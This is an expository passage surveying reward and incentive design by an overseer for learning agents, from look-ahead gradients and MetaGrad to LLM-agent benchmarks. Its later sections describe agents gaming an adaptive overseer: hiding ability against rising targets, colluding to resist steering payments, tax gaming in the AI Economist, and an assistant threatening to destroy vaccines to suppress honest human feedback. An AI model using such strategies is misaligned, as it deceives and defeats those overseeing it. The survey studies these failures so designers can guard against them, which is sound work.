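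The overseer could identify an avaricious agent only by paying it enough to cross its threshold, because below that level it behaved exactly like an ordinary learner. The agents also slowed down according to a formula on the overseer's list. They hadn't learned to hold out for more money and couldn't change tactics when the overseer began to test them.

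## Training an overseer to predict how agents learn

An overseer that can't calculate in advance what rewards to give agents can try to learn this from experience, but ordinary reinforcement learning struggles. A reward changes an agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it, often many episodes later, so the overseer's return in the episode when it gives the reward doesn't show whether the reward helped. Several methods avoid this delay by having the overseer predict how its rewards will change the agents.

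### The look-ahead gradient

Suppose that the overseer's rule has adjustable parameters $\phi$, such as the size of a subsidy, and that the overseer wants to maximise $W$, the sum of the agents' base returns. Let $V_i^f$ be the discounted shaping reward that agent $i$ can expect. A naive learner's next step takes it to

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\big(V_i+V_i^f\big)$$

$W$ depends on the agents' policies and not directly on $\phi$, so changing the rule would have no effect on $W$ if the policies stayed the same. But the rule affects the agents' next parameters, and the chain rule gives its effect on $W$ through them:

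$$\nabla_\phi W(\theta')=\sum_i\big(\nabla_\phi\theta_i'\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_i'}W(\theta'),\qquad \nabla_\phi\theta_i'=\alpha\,\nabla_\phi\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i^f$$

The first factor measures how far a small change in the rule moves agent $i$ in one learning step, and the second measures how much that move raises $W$. The overseer adjusts $\phi$ along this gradient, the agents take a learning step, and the process repeats.

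Baumann and colleagues derived this rule for their planning agent. They evaluate the second factor at the agents' current parameters, which is accurate when the learning steps are small. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes the same approximation for a single learner, assuming that the objective's gradient changes little between the old and new parameters.

In the subsidised prisoner's dilemma, $\phi$ is the subsidy $c$, and an agent that cooperates with probability $p_i$ expects to receive $c\,p_i$. Raising $c$ by one unit lengthens its next step by $\alpha p_i(1-p_i)$. Each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total base reward whatever the partner does, so $W$ rises by $2p_i(1-p_i)$ per unit of $\theta_i$. The overseer's gradient is therefore

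$$\frac{dW}{dc}\approx 2\alpha\sum_i\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)^2$$

This gradient is positive even when $c$ is well below 1 and the agents are still learning to defect. The overseer can therefore learn that it should offer larger rewards before any reward has worked. But the gradient is about 360 times smaller when both agents cooperate 1% of the time than when they cooperate 25%, so the overseer has to act before the agents settle on defection.

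Nothing in this gradient stops the subsidy from rising once cooperation is routine. Baumann and colleagues therefore subtract a cost from the overseer's objective:

$$W(\theta')-\lambda\,\lVert V^f\rVert$$

Here $V^f$ lists the expected shaping rewards of all the agents, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the overseer gives to their size. Fines count toward this size as well as payments. A subsidy of $c$ and a fine of $c$ have the same effect on learning, but the subsidy has an expected size of $c\,p$ and the fine $c(1-p)$. The subsidy is therefore smaller in expectation when agents cooperate less than half the time, and the fine is smaller when they cooperate more.

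The cost term also makes the overseer reduce its incentives for some agents. With the experiments' values of $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0002$, an overseer that can only pay both agents the same subsidy would raise it while they cooperate between about 0.7% and 91% of the time, and lower it otherwise. For a fine, the range is about 9% to 99%.

### Cooperation with and without the planning agent

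Baumann and colleagues tested the planning agent on three games in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The games differ in what the agents earn when only one of them cooperates. Chicken is a game in which an agent does better by cooperating with a defector than by defecting as well. In each game, the agents began by cooperating 25% of the time and learned for 4,000 episodes. The overseer could add or subtract at most 3 per agent. The last three rows give the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

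| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a lone cooperator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff to a lone defector | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| No overseer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the overseer | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after the overseer stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the overseer first learned to reward cooperation. Once the agents cooperated with high probability, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection, which had become rare. The added rewards averaged 0.77 per round over the whole run and approached zero towards the end.

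The benefit in chicken was smaller than the rates of cooperation suggest. Without the overseer, the agents already earned a total of 5.44 per round, close to the 5.5 they get when one exploits the other. With the overseer, they earned 5.995.

In a second version, the overseer could move rewards between the agents but not change their total. Cooperation remained at 98.9% in chicken but fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. The average and spread in the stag hunt are consistent with seven runs with almost full cooperation and three with almost none. These failures seem to come from the learning process and not from the restriction itself, because a transfer of more than 1 from a lone defector to its partner would make cooperation dominant in this game. Baumann and colleagues instead suggest that redistribution is weak in the stag hunt because it can't make mutual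 cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so.

These results depended on exact knowledge of the agents' expected returns. When the overseer estimated those returns from play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3% and the average added reward rose to 3.31 per round. The overseer also needs the agents' parameters. Baumann and colleagues propose estimating these from observed actions, but leave testing this to future work.

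The method worked in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma but was less reliable in a game with several states. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, the agents cooperated more than if both had taken every coin they could, but the level of cooperation varied widely and was never complete. In one run, an agent did much worse than if both had taken every coin they could, possibly because the overseer rewarded or punished picking up coins regardless of their colour.

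### Why cooperation sometimes outlasts the overseer

After the overseer stops, each agent follows the gradient of its base return again. If its partner cooperates with probability $q$, this gradient is

$$p(1-p)\big(-\text{greed}\cdot q-\text{fear}\cdot(1-q)\big)$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator (greed) and 1 by defecting against a defector (fear). The bracket is therefore always −1, and the agents return to defection no matter how long they have cooperated.

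In the stag hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so the bracket is $2q-1$. The agents initially cooperated 25% of the time, below the threshold of one half, and the overseer raised cooperation well above it. The agents' own learning then kept it there, as in the previous section's stag hunt.

In chicken, greed is 0.5 and fear is −1, so the bracket is $1-1.5q$. An agent whose partner nearly always cooperates therefore learns to defect. As it does, its partner has more reason to cooperate, and the pair moves towards one agent exploiting the other. The probability of mutual cooperation is zero in the equilibria where one agent exploits the other, and 44% in the mixed equilibrium, where each cooperates two-thirds of the time. The average of 53.8% is higher than both, so some runs were still changing after 4,000 episodes.

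Before withdrawing, an overseer therefore has to check that its target is an equilibrium of the base game and that the agents have reached a point from which they will move towards it unaided. High cooperation at the time of withdrawal is not enough, since it was about 99% in all three games.

### Designs that use the agents' parameters

Later designs differ mainly in what the overseer has to know about the agents. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let the agents reward one another. Each agent, called a LIO agent, has an ordinary policy and a separate function that sets the rewards it gives the others. It trains this function on its own base return, using the look-ahead gradient through the recipients' updates. LOLA, an earlier opponent-shaping method, uses the same kind of gradient, but its agents influence others through their actions. A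 LIO agent also waits until the recipients have updated and measures its return under their new policies, which is more accurate than predicting it beforehand.

Yang and colleagues introduced a game called Escape Room, in which an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only while enough others hold a lever. Each agent holding the lever loses 1. The best total is 9 with two agents, when one holds the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two hold it. LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners ended below zero, and learners that treated giving a reward as just another action succeeded only in some runs.

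The same gradient also works for an overseer with selfish aims. When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent learned to reward its partner for cooperating while it defected. The pair's total reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected apples and gave it rewards, and their total reward approached what a single controller of both agents achieved. Once the cleaner had become reliable, however, the other agent's incentive function began to reward cleaning attempts that missed the waste. Yang and colleagues think it may have forgotten the difference between hits and misses because it no longer saw misses, which suggests that an overseer can lose the data that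 kept its rule accurate once it succeeds.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) returns to a central overseer, called MetaGrad. The agents are ordinary learners that can't pay one another, and the overseer has access to their parameters and gradients. In an Escape Room with five agents, two pull levers and lose 1 each, while the other three earn 10 each. The overseer has to pay each lever-puller slightly more than 1, so the best total after payments is about 26, which MetaGrad reached. It also reached the optimum of about 40 with ten agents, five of them lever-pullers. An overseer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for its settings. Baumann and colleagues' method did worse than MetaGrad and was numerically unstable.

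MetaGrad also set taxes in a simulated economy where agents with different skills gathered resources, traded and built houses. The overseer's objective was productivity multiplied by equality. MetaGrad scored higher on this objective than both US federal tax rates and a planner modelled on the AI Economist, which learns taxes by ordinary reinforcement learning.

One run that started with pretrained agents showed the limits of looking only one step ahead. After 1,300 episodes, MetaGrad had raised its score by taxing skilled agents heavily and making incomes nearly equal. The agents then worked less, and activity reached its lowest point at around episode 8,900. The taxes had improved equality at once, but productivity fell only after more learning steps than the gradient covered. The overseer later changed the taxes, and productivity recovered.

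### Designs that rerun the learning process

An overseer that can restart the agents' learning as often as it likes can look further ahead. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) keep the overseer's rule fixed while new agents learn, add up the overseer's return over the whole process, and only then adjust the rule. If the overseer can't calculate the gradient through the whole process, it tries many slightly different rules and moves towards the ones that did best. This version doesn't need access to the agents' parameters.

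Balaguer and colleagues first had the trained agent play 12 two-player games with a partner that learned for 50 steps. The agent matched the best standard strategy in 11 games and beat every standard strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. They then trained an overseer to divide a common fund. Four participants with unequal endowments chose how much to contribute, and the fund grew by 60% before the overseer shared it out. The overseer's rule produced more total welfare than equal shares or shares proportional to contributions, both with artificial learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The human evidence is somewhat more limited than 236 full groups would provide, because 39% of the responses were random substitutes for people who had dropped out. The researchers excluded these responses from the analysis.

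Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, had already used a similar loop without a gradient for the overseer. They simulated the agents under each candidate rule until the agents reached an equilibrium, then chose the next candidate using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs few trials. They waited for an equilibrium because updating the overseer and the agents at the same time is generally not guaranteed to converge.

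The proofs cover potential games, in which, whenever an agent changes its policy, a single function shared by all agents changes by the same amount as that agent's return. This function is not the potential function used in reward shaping. Many models of traffic congestion have this property. On a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads representing part of London, the search took 150 trials to find three roads where tolls reduced congestion. In a second task, it brought the spatial distribution of 2,000 simulated agents close to a target. The overseer needs a simulator and a good description of the agents' goals, and errors in either could make the chosen tolls wrong for real drivers.

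### Learning from the agents' behaviour

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) trains an overseer without predicting the agents' updates. The overseer records states, actions and rewards, and uses them to estimate each action's long-run value to the agent, including the added rewards, and to the group. It then adjusts the added rewards until the action that is best for the group is also best for the agent. The gradient passes through the overseer's own estimates, so the overseer doesn't need to know how the agents learn.

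IQ-Flow reached totals of 28 and 45 in the two Escape Rooms used for MetaGrad. MetaGrad's totals of 26 and 40 represent the same outcomes, but are lower because they subtract the payments, which Guresti and colleagues don't do. When Guresti and colleagues implemented MetaGrad themselves, it did about as badly as no overseer in the larger room, so its earlier success there may depend on details of the set-up.

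In Cleanup, agents trained with IQ-Flow did as well in good runs as agents that shared all rewards, but results varied widely late in training as the agents' policies moved away from what the overseer had learned. Restarting the agents every 1,000 episodes made training stable. Guresti and colleagues also froze a trained rule and gave it to new agents, which learned much faster than agents with shared rewards.

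### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has weakened two of the earlier requirements, that the overseer know how agents respond and that it wait for them to reach an equilibrium. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers an overseer that doesn't know the agents' costs, so it can't calculate the hypergradient, which is the full effect of an incentive on the overseer's objective, including the effect of shifting the agents' equilibrium. The paper proposes a rule for setting incentives without the hypergradient. If the agents adapt on a faster timescale than the overseer, behaviour and incentives converge to the social optimum under any learning rule that tracks the equilibrium in the long run. The result concerns games with a unique socially optimal incentive, so it doesn't settle equilibrium selection in general.

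Other overseers influence agents while estimating their preferences. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), by the same three researchers, the overseer alternates between incentives that test the agents and incentives based on its current estimates. In the long run, its average regret relative to a fully informed overseer becomes as small as possible. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) also combines testing agents with influencing them, for agents with quadratic costs in a system with linear dynamics. The payments sum to zero across the agents, so the overseer needs no budget. The simulated example is pollution that crosses borders.

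In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) first estimates workable payments, then uses them to steer the agents. He shows that the total welfare loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the agents have low regret and explore enough. These designs require less knowledge of the agents' parameters than Baumann and colleagues' method, but their guarantees rely on assumptions about the game or about how well the agents learn.

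### Incentives for language-model agents

A language model in use often adapts to new text in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The look-ahead gradient predicts a change in parameters, so it doesn't describe this kind of adaptation. Designers of incentives for such agents have so far used other language models as overseers, or tested rules written in advance.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets tax rates in seven income brackets for 100 simulated workers. A small language model plays each worker and chooses its weekly hours. A tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives the workers time to adapt before the next change. *LLM Economist* compares the tax-setting model with 2024 US federal rates and with a schedule calculated once from a standard formula in economics.

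Other overseers change what the agents read instead of their rewards. The overseer in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reads the agents' contexts, adds rules to their prompts and changes how they communicate. The paper leaves changes to payoffs for future work. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the overseer chooses the instructions, feedback and tools for a second system that writes policies for a social dilemma. Because the second system follows instructions, the overseer mainly has to decide what information to show it.

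Tests of fixed rules show that payments can influence current models, some more than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) applied five mechanisms, including payments, penalties and contracts, to six models in 1,535 games. Without these mechanisms, the models' average score for choosing the outcome with the highest total welfare was 0.62. A mediator was most effective, raising the score by 0.31, but the effects differed considerably between models. *CoopEval* (2026) compared four families of mechanisms on six models in four single-round dilemmas. A single round can show whether a model understands a rule, but not whether the model would learn to exploit an overseer that keeps revising the rule.

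### Agents that model the overseer

All the designs for artificial learners assume that agents respond to rewards without trying to influence the overseer's next rule. In the prisoner's dilemma with a subsidy, the look-ahead gradient is largest when the agents cooperate half the time, and the cost term makes the overseer reduce the subsidy once they cooperate more than 91% of the time. An agent that understood this could keep its subsidy high by cooperating only about half the time, because the overseer would take this as a sign that further payments would work.

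Baumann and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that agents in adversarial settings may hide their inner workings, and recommend building agents whose intentions are as transparent as possible. In the LIO paper, Yang and colleagues note that their agents can't refuse a reward, whereas a more intelligent agent might accept only some. They also suggest capturing longer-term effects by calculating the gradient through several of the recipients' updates, but the overseer would still treat the recipients as naive learners.

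In the MetaGrad paper, Yang and colleagues set aside mechanism design's usual concern that agents may misreport their preferences. They argue that a reinforcement learner has no fixed private preferences, because its reward function includes the incentives and changes with them. This answers the concern about misreporting, but an agent can also influence later incentives through its actions.

IQ-Flow makes no assumption about how the agents learn, but it learns from data that they produce. The agents could therefore distort its estimates until its designers freeze the rule it uses to set rewards. The Good Shepherd also keeps its rule fixed while participants respond, and Mguni and colleagues choose their tolls in simulation. Fixing the rule removes the incentive to manipulate it only if the designer doesn't use the participants' behaviour to train a replacement.

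Work on far-sighted followers addresses the assumption. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) warns that such agents can manipulate an overseer's learning, sometimes by deception. Güçlü and colleagues describe the effect on a leader who first explores and then commits to what she has learned. If the follower responds myopically, she can keep her total regret over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt{T}$, so her average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. A far-sighted follower may benefit from making her total regret grow in proportion to $T$, which keeps the average from approaching zero.

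## Checking whether far-sighted agents gain by gaming the overseer

A designer can look for incentives to mislead an overseer before training any agents. Let $m$ be the state of an adaptive overseer, such as its current subsidy. This state helps determine the next payment $f$, and an agent's action $a$ changes it to $m'$. If the other agents keep their behaviour the same, the most that an agent can earn is

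$$V(m)=\max_a\big(r(a)+f(m,a)+\delta\,V(m')\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight the agent gives to the next round or episode relative to the present one. An agent that considers only the present maximises just the first two terms, so tests on such agents can miss an incentive that comes from the third. The designer has to solve the whole problem and check whether the best policy is the behaviour the overseer wants. Agents may also gain by acting together, which needs a separate calculation. Each of the three invented overseers below has a rule that seems reasonable until agents look ahead.

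### Paying an agent to return to cooperation

Suppose an overseer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is meant to correct occasional defections with little added reward. It adds 2 to an agent's reward for cooperating, but only in the round after that agent defected. If the partner cooperates, an agent that has just defected earns 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting again. A designer who tests only how agents respond after a defection would see them return to cooperation every time.

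Over several rounds, an agent with a partner who always cooperates can earn:

| Agent's policy | Rewards | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Alternate between defecting and cooperating | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 |

The rule rewards the defection it was meant to correct. Steady cooperation is never the best policy, because the overseer gives no bonus for it. Changing the size of the bonus doesn't help. If the bonus is above 1, the best policy is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and if it is below 1, the best policy is to always defect.

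If both agents alternate in step between defecting and cooperating, each earns 1 when they defect and 5 when they cooperate, for an average of 3, the same as if they had always cooperated. But their combined base reward averages 4 per round instead of 6, and the overseer supplies the other 2.

The rule can also destroy cooperation that the agents would have maintained without it. Against tit-for-tat at $\delta=0.9$, always cooperating is worth 30. The overseer's payments raise the value of defecting every other round from about 21 to about 30.5, so a patient agent that used to cooperate now does slightly better by alternating.

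### Targets that rise with performance

A rule can preserve every equilibrium within an episode and still create a bad incentive between episodes. Devlin and Kudenko showed that when potentials change over time, shaping lowers an agent's return by the potential of the start state when the episode begins. The agent can't change that potential during the episode, but it can influence it during the previous episode if the overseer bases the potential on past results.

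Suppose that the overseer sets the start-state potential to the agent's base return in the last episode. This may seem sensible, since the last return is a recent estimate of the state's value. If the overseer handles all the other potentials correctly and $U_k$ is the base return in episode $k$, the agent receives $U_k-U_{k-1}$. Its discounted total over all episodes is

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\delta^k\,(U_k-U_{k-1})=(1-\delta)\sum_{k\ge0}\delta^k\,U_k-U_{-1}$$

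where $U_{-1}$ is the return that set the first target. An extra unit earned now adds 1 to this episode's return and takes 1 from the next, which is worth $\delta$ to the agent today. The net value is $1-\delta$, or 0.1 at $\delta=0.9$. An agent that considers one episode at a time still values the unit at 1.

If the agent cares only about its base return, this doesn't change its choices, because the value of every episode shrinks by the same factor. The problem arises when the agent also cares about things the overseer doesn't measure. Suppose earning the extra unit takes effort that the agent counts as a loss of 0.5. A short-sighted agent makes the effort because the unit is worth 1 to it, while a far-sighted one doesn't because the unit is worth only 0.1 to it. If both know which episode is the last, the far-sighted agent makes the effort in that one, since no later target depends on it.

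Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. In its model, an enterprise weighs the reward for better results now against the harder targets that will follow. Factory workers knew the effect long before then. A worker in a tyre plant told the sociologist Stanley Mathewson, for a study published in 1931, that management cut the rate per piece after workers had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day. From then on, the workers were careful to earn no more than $7.

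Weitzman's planner commits in advance to a formula for revising targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; published as an article in 1985) studies a planner that can't commit. This planner is closer to an overseer that estimates what an agent can do and then sets whatever terms seem best. The planner faces a firm whose productivity is either high or low, and only the firm knows which. In each of two periods, the planner offers a fixed sum and a bonus $b$ per unit of output, and the firm decides how much to produce.

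In the second period, a planner that knows the firm is productive can set terms that leave it no profit. A planner that is unsure has to offer terms on which an unproductive firm would at least break even, and a productive firm makes a profit on those terms. The productive firm therefore has a reason to produce as little as an unproductive one in the first period. Let $\Delta(b)$ be the first-period profit it gives up by doing so, and $\Pi(\nu)$ its second-period profit if the planner then believes that the firm is unproductive with probability $\nu$. With $\nu_1$ as the planner's initial belief, the outcome is:

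| Condition | What the productive firm does in the first period |
|---|---|
| $\Delta(b)\le\delta\,\Pi(\nu_1)$ | Always hides its productivity |
| $\delta\,\Pi(\nu_1)<\Delta(b)<\delta\,\Pi(1)$ | Hides it some of the time, at random |
| $\Delta(b)\ge\delta\,\Pi(1)$ | Reveals it |

Freixas and colleagues give an example in which a firm with productivity $\theta$ pays $ky^2/2\theta$ to produce $y$ units. If the bonus is the same in both periods, hiding costs the productive firm $b^2(\theta_H-\theta_L)^2/2k\theta_H$ in the first period and gains it $b^2(\theta_H-\theta_L)/2k$ in the second. It therefore gains by hiding whenever

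$$\delta>1-\frac{\theta_L}{\theta_H}$$

A firm that could be twice as productive as it pretends to be will hide its ability if $\delta$ is above 0.5. A firm that could be ten times as productive will do so only if $\delta$ is above 0.9, because it would have to give up much more output. Small differences in ability are therefore easier to conceal than large ones.

An overseer may have to pay to learn the truth. If the agent loses more by hiding as the bonus rises, as in this example, the best first-period bonus is never lower than the best single-period bonus and is sometimes higher. An overseer that chooses each payment for its immediate effect would miss this reason to pay more.

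### How often people hold back

Laboratory experiments show that many, but not all, people restrict their output when they can see that it will count against them. In an experiment Chaudhuri published in 1998, most participants revealed their ability even when a better-informed opponent could have used it against them, and those opponents often didn't. The game was fairly complex and had no familiar setting, which may have made it hard to learn.

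In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran a version of the game with Chinese students and managers. Play moved only gradually, and never completely, towards the outcome in which productive firms imitate unproductive ones. Multiplying the payoffs by five increased strategic play early on. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers increased strategic play among the managers but had little effect on the students.

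The clearest numbers come from Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, who reduced the problem to two choices. A firm rents a food stand to a worker, who chooses high or low output. The firm then sets a low or high rent for a second stage that lasts twice as long. Human participants played the firms and the talented workers, while computers played the less talented workers, who could afford only the low rent. If the firm treats high output as proof of talent, a talented worker who chooses high output in the second stage earns:

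| First-stage output | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

When the game had only one stage, talented workers chose high output 92.9% of the time. In the two-stage game, the share fell to 37.9% in the first stage and rose to 94.6% in the second, when they no longer had a reason to hide their talent. They had good reason to hold back in the first stage, because firms charged the high rent after 92.5% of high outputs but only 11.9% of low ones. Of the 14 talented workers, four always chose high output, one chose almost at random, and nine rarely chose high output.

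Competition nearly stopped talented workers from hiding their talent. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers chose high output in the first stage every time, since they could leave a firm that raised the rent. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers chose high output 88.4% of the time, because they had less to gain from hiding their talent if the firm might not hire them again. An overseer that every agent has to deal with is more like the case without competition, because the agents can't leave it and it can't easily replace them.

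In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016), participants filled and sealed envelopes for a university's alumni association. They worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. A control group kept that rate in the second period and averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first and 44.7 in the second. Other participants knew that if they completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period, their rate would fall to 10 cents in the second. At the control group's average speed, a worker would earn $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first period and $11.39 by working at full speed in both. Even the fastest worker would earn more by stopping at 29, $18.40 instead of $17.10.

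Participants who faced this threshold on their own restricted their output significantly. In another condition, a whole group of seven had its rate cut if at least four members exceeded 29, and Cardella and Depew found very little restriction. One person's restraint would rarely change the outcome, so each had a reason to work at full speed and let others hold back. But when the groups could talk privately for three minutes beforehand, the ratchet effect returned.

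Holding back also made people less productive later, probably because they had less practice. An overseer that provokes this behaviour in learning agents could therefore lose the output they withhold and also leave them with less experience of the actions it wants them to master.

Outside the laboratory, the ratchet effect is harder to measure because an employer rarely knows how much a worker could have produced. Experiments avoid this problem by setting people's abilities or measuring them in a control group. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers and executives, uses a model to show that earlier statistical tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. It proposes measuring whether good past performance makes managers see their targets as harder.

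### Agents that resist together

The groups that talked before filling envelopes protected their pay by acting together, and agents can resist steering payments in the same way. Suppose two agents choose between actions A and B. Each earns 5 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but the overseer wants both to choose B, perhaps because A harms a third party.

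The overseer uses the kind of promise that steers no-regret learners. It offers $5+\alpha$ to an agent that plays B alone and $\alpha$ to each agent if both play B. The payoffs to the agent choosing the row become:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 5 | 0 |
| Play B | 5 + α | 2 + α |

B is now strictly dominant, so no-regret learners will end up playing it almost all the time. But when $\alpha$ is below 3, both agents would be better off if they both played A. The overseer has created a prisoner's dilemma in which A is cooperation and B is defection.

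Far-sighted agents can sustain A by threatening permanent retaliation. Each plays A until the other plays B, and from then on always plays B. The threat is credible because B is the best response in every later round. An agent that breaks the arrangement gains $\alpha$ once and then earns $2+\alpha$ instead of 5 in every later round. It has no reason to break it if

$$\frac{5}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\alpha+\frac{\delta\,(2+\alpha)}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\frac{\alpha}{3}$$

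At $\alpha=0.1$, a discount factor of just 0.034 is enough. The overseer pays only when someone plays B, so it pays nothing here, and its low costs could be mistaken for success.

The overseer has to set $\alpha$ above 2.7 to defeat this threat at $\delta=0.9$. It then pays the pair more than 5.4 in every round where both play B. Resistance becomes easier if the overseer reduces $\alpha$ over time, as the steering method does to keep its average payments small. The steering guarantee doesn't cover these agents, because they have a regret of $\alpha$ in each round.

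The condition shows only that the agents can sustain A. Playing B in every round is also an equilibrium, and independent learners might never discover the threat. But if the agents are patient and can recognise one another's deviations, the designer can't rely on B being dominant in a single round.

### Tax gaming in the AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained simulated workers who learned to exploit the taxes an overseer set. The workers gather materials, trade and build houses, much as in the economy where MetaGrad set taxes. Each episode has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the overseer, a neural network called the planner, sets tax rates for seven income brackets. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can observe what workers earn and own but not their skills. Its objective is again productivity multiplied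 by equality, while each worker's reward rises with money and falls with labour.

The workers learn how to respond to the taxes while the planner learns which taxes produce the best response, so each keeps changing the other's problem. High taxes early in training can also discourage workers from learning to work at all. The designers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced the planner and gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness in its choices.

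Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published a revised version in which the tax rates are highly random at first. Workers learn to respond to many schedules before the planner begins to optimise. When the planner began too early, it failed to improve, partly because the workers' poor choices gave it misleading feedback.

The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates optimal tax rates for a one-period economy from the distribution of incomes and their sensitivity to taxes. In a one-period simulation, the planner learned nearly the same rates as the formula. In the longer game, it did better:

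| Version | Workers | Gain in equality × productivity | Gain in weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 16% | |
| 2022 | 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 2022 | 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

Weighted utility gives more weight to workers with low incomes. The planner trained separately for each objective. The formula assumes that one worker's response to taxes doesn't affect other workers, but in the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes made the most skilled builder buy fewer materials, which reduced the incomes of the less skilled workers who sold them.

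The workers also learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. For example, if the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming to distinguish it from tax evasion, which was impossible because workers couldn't hide income. It appeared under the planner and the Saez formula, which both taxed some high incomes at lower rates than smaller ones. They didn't observe it under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

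The planner still outperformed the other tax systems while workers behaved this way. This is some evidence of robustness, since the planner had trained with workers who were free to game it, but it doesn't show how much harm the gaming did. To measure the workers' savings, Zheng and colleagues compared the tax a worker owed with the tax it would have owed if it had earned its average income in every period. This comparison captures how workers exploited the shape of the tax schedule, but not whether they also influenced later rates. They could have done so because the planner sets rates according to the state of the economy. The workers' rewards also ended with each episode, so they had no reason to distort what the planner learned for future episodes, as a far-sighted agent might.

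The 2020 experiments with people leave the same question open, because the tax schedule didn't respond to the participants and so they couldn't manipulate it. Groups of four played a simplified game for money, without trading, under a fixed schedule taken from the simulations. The schedule did about as well as the Saez rates on equality and productivity, and better on weighted welfare. Participants did find strategies that the simulated workers hadn't learned, such as blocking rivals' access to resources. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in ways the model includes. A tax that works in the simulation even when agents game it could still fail if people were able to hide their income.

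### Manipulating what another agent learns to want

So far, agents have changed the overseer's payments to benefit themselves directly. An agent may also want to change another agent's behavior by changing the rewards it learns, which is possible when agents learn their rewards from human feedback. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game with two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant. The assistants make two types of vaccine. Each human knows how much they value each type, but their assistant has to infer this from what the human says.

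A human's preference is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the reward from $N_1$ vaccines of the first type and $N_2$ of the second is

$$R=\theta N_1+(1-\theta)N_2$$

The assistants can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds honest feedback. The human's best response is to give in, which prevents the other assistant from learning what its human wants. The manipulator doesn't need access to the other assistant's reward function because it can influence the person who supplies the feedback. An overseer that bases its rewards on human feedback has the same vulnerability, and monitoring the agent that receives the rewards might not reveal the manipulation.

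Ward (2022), in an informal account of the work, defines an incentive to manipulate as an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that leaves that player worse off. He also proves that if a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and its choice doesn't depend on what the target wants, then the target's behaviour provides no information about the target's reward. For example, if every human under threat asks for the first type of vaccine, an observer can't tell which of them prefer it. Ward adds that this information can be lost even without manipulation if the observer doesn't know whether any took place.

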